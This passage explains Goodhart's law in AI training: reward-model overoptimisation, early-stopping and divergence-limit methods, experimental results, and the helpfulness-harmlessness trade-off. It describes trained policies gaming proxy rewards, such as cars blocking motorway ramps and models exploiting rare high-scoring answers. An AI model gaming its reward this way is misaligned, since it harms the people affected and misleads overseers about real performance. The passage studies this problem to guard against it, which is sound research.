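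Improving the reward model is one way to distinguish the two explanations. Scoring the measured features more accurately should reduce losses caused by errors, but it won't protect a competing feature that the score leaves out. Gao and colleagues found smaller losses with larger reward models. But a larger model may also detect qualities that a smaller one misses, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

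Raychev and colleagues found a case closer to a sacrificed feature. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't measure how common an opening is across all the stories, so variety is unmeasured even by the gold judge. The gold rating can therefore peak when the stories would already bore someone who reads many of them. We don't know whether the policy had to give up variety to write better individual stories or lost it merely because training didn't reward variety.

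### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same curve in small simulated environments with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because real designers don't choose proxies at random.

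They explain the fall geometrically. A policy corresponds to a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies have a fixed total, so more time in one state means less in others, and the possible lists form a shape with flat sides. Training typically starts inside the shape and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of true reward, true reward rises too. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, and true reward may then start to fall.

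This is similar to using up slack and then moving along a frontier. But true reward can also keep rising along a side, and in most of the experiments it did not fall.

Karwowski and colleagues use this explanation to decide when to stop training. The designer first states the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change falls below the sine of that angle times its maximum rate, which is the rate of gain in the proxy's own direction. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within the stated angle would start to fall.

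The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it often stopped too early. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule requires the designer to know roughly how wrong the proxy is before training starts, whereas Neth's chill optimization requires someone to notice things getting worse. If the stated angle is too small, the rule may give no protection.

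In language models, a penalty on drift can work like early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and that a KL penalty only made the score settle sooner. A strict penalty can also prevent useful training. When Raychev and colleagues reduced their penalty from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. They found no point in this range where loosening the penalty further did more harm than good overall, though one might exist below 0.002.

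### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues ask how far a policy can safely depart from its reference policy. They count a reward as a proxy if it correlates with true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But when the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the ramps onto a motorway. Traffic already on the motorway went faster, while drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Road space is limited, so this is a real trade-off between drivers on the motorway and drivers waiting to join it.

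Their guarantee uses *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), another measure of how different two policies are. If r is the correlation between the proxy and true reward under the reference policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation. The formula then guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations if χ² is 1, but only that it falls by no more than 0.25 standard deviations if χ² is 4.

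The guarantee holds only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy would never do, the designer has an estimate of r, and the divergence covers the situations the policy gets into as well as what it does in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin each time still left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Even when these conditions are met, Laidlaw and colleagues don't promise an improvement, because there may be no policy for which the right-hand side is above zero.

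The choice of divergence matters most for rare answers with very high scores. Suppose the reference policy gives some answer once in a million times, and the trained policy gives it once in a thousand. If the answer scores 1,000 points above average, the average score rises by about 1. The KL divergence is about 0.006, but χ² is about 1. A limit on χ² therefore restricts this kind of exploitation much more strongly than a limit on KL divergence.

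The table gives the true reward in four of their tests, including the best result from any kind of limit they tried. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without a limit | Proxy with the best limit | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
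| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not reported |

Optimising the proxies without a limit made every result worse than the reference policy's. With a suitable limit, optimising the same proxies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on true reward in the traffic and diabetes tests. It achieved only about 21% in the pandemic test, where the proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions.

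These figures are favourable because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each limit using true reward, which a designer often can't measure. Keeping a policy close to its reference also restricts how much it can improve on that reference. If the reference policy almost never behaves well, a strict limit will keep the new policy from doing so too.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

People often describe a trade-off in language models between *helpfulness*, which means giving users what they need, and *harmlessness*, which means not helping anyone cause damage. Maximising either goal alone would sacrifice the other, since a system that refuses every request is useless and one that never refuses will help with crimes.

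Between the extremes, much depends on how well the system can tell dangerous requests from innocent ones. The table uses invented numbers for a system that receives 900 innocent requests and 100 dangerous ones.

| Method | Innocent requests answered | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter, loose | 850 | 60 |
| Keyword filter, strict | 650 | 85 |
| The model's own judgement | 860 | 88 |
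| The model after further training | 880 | 95 |

Tightening the keyword filter catches 25 more dangerous requests but blocks 200 more innocent ones. This tradeoff may reflect the limits of the filter rather than the frontier. A filter that blocks the word "kill" also blocks questions about how to kill a frozen computer program, which the model may already be able to recognise as innocent. If it can, letting the model decide what to block improves both results without any new ability, so it removes slack.

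Further training makes the model better at telling requests apart. As with the electric locomotives in the copper mines, this counts as moving the frontier if the feasible set includes only what the present model can do, and as removing slack if the set includes everything developers already know how to train.

Researchers need separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness to find out which has happened. The gold scores in the experiments by Gao and by Laidlaw combine everything into one number, so a rise in helpfulness could hide a fall in harmlessness. Researchers also have to compare a new method with the old one at every level of strictness, because a badly chosen setting can make the old method look worse than it is.

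Apparent improvements can disappear under this kind of comparison. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty allowed higher proxy scores at a given amount of drift but didn't measurably improve the gold score at the same drift.

Better judgement can't remove every conflict. A locksmith and a burglar may type the same question about a lock, and a system that receives only the question can't help one and refuse the other. It could give both a partial answer, which would be less useful to the locksmith. Or it could ask for proof of occupation, but then the locksmith would have to give up some time and privacy to get the same help.
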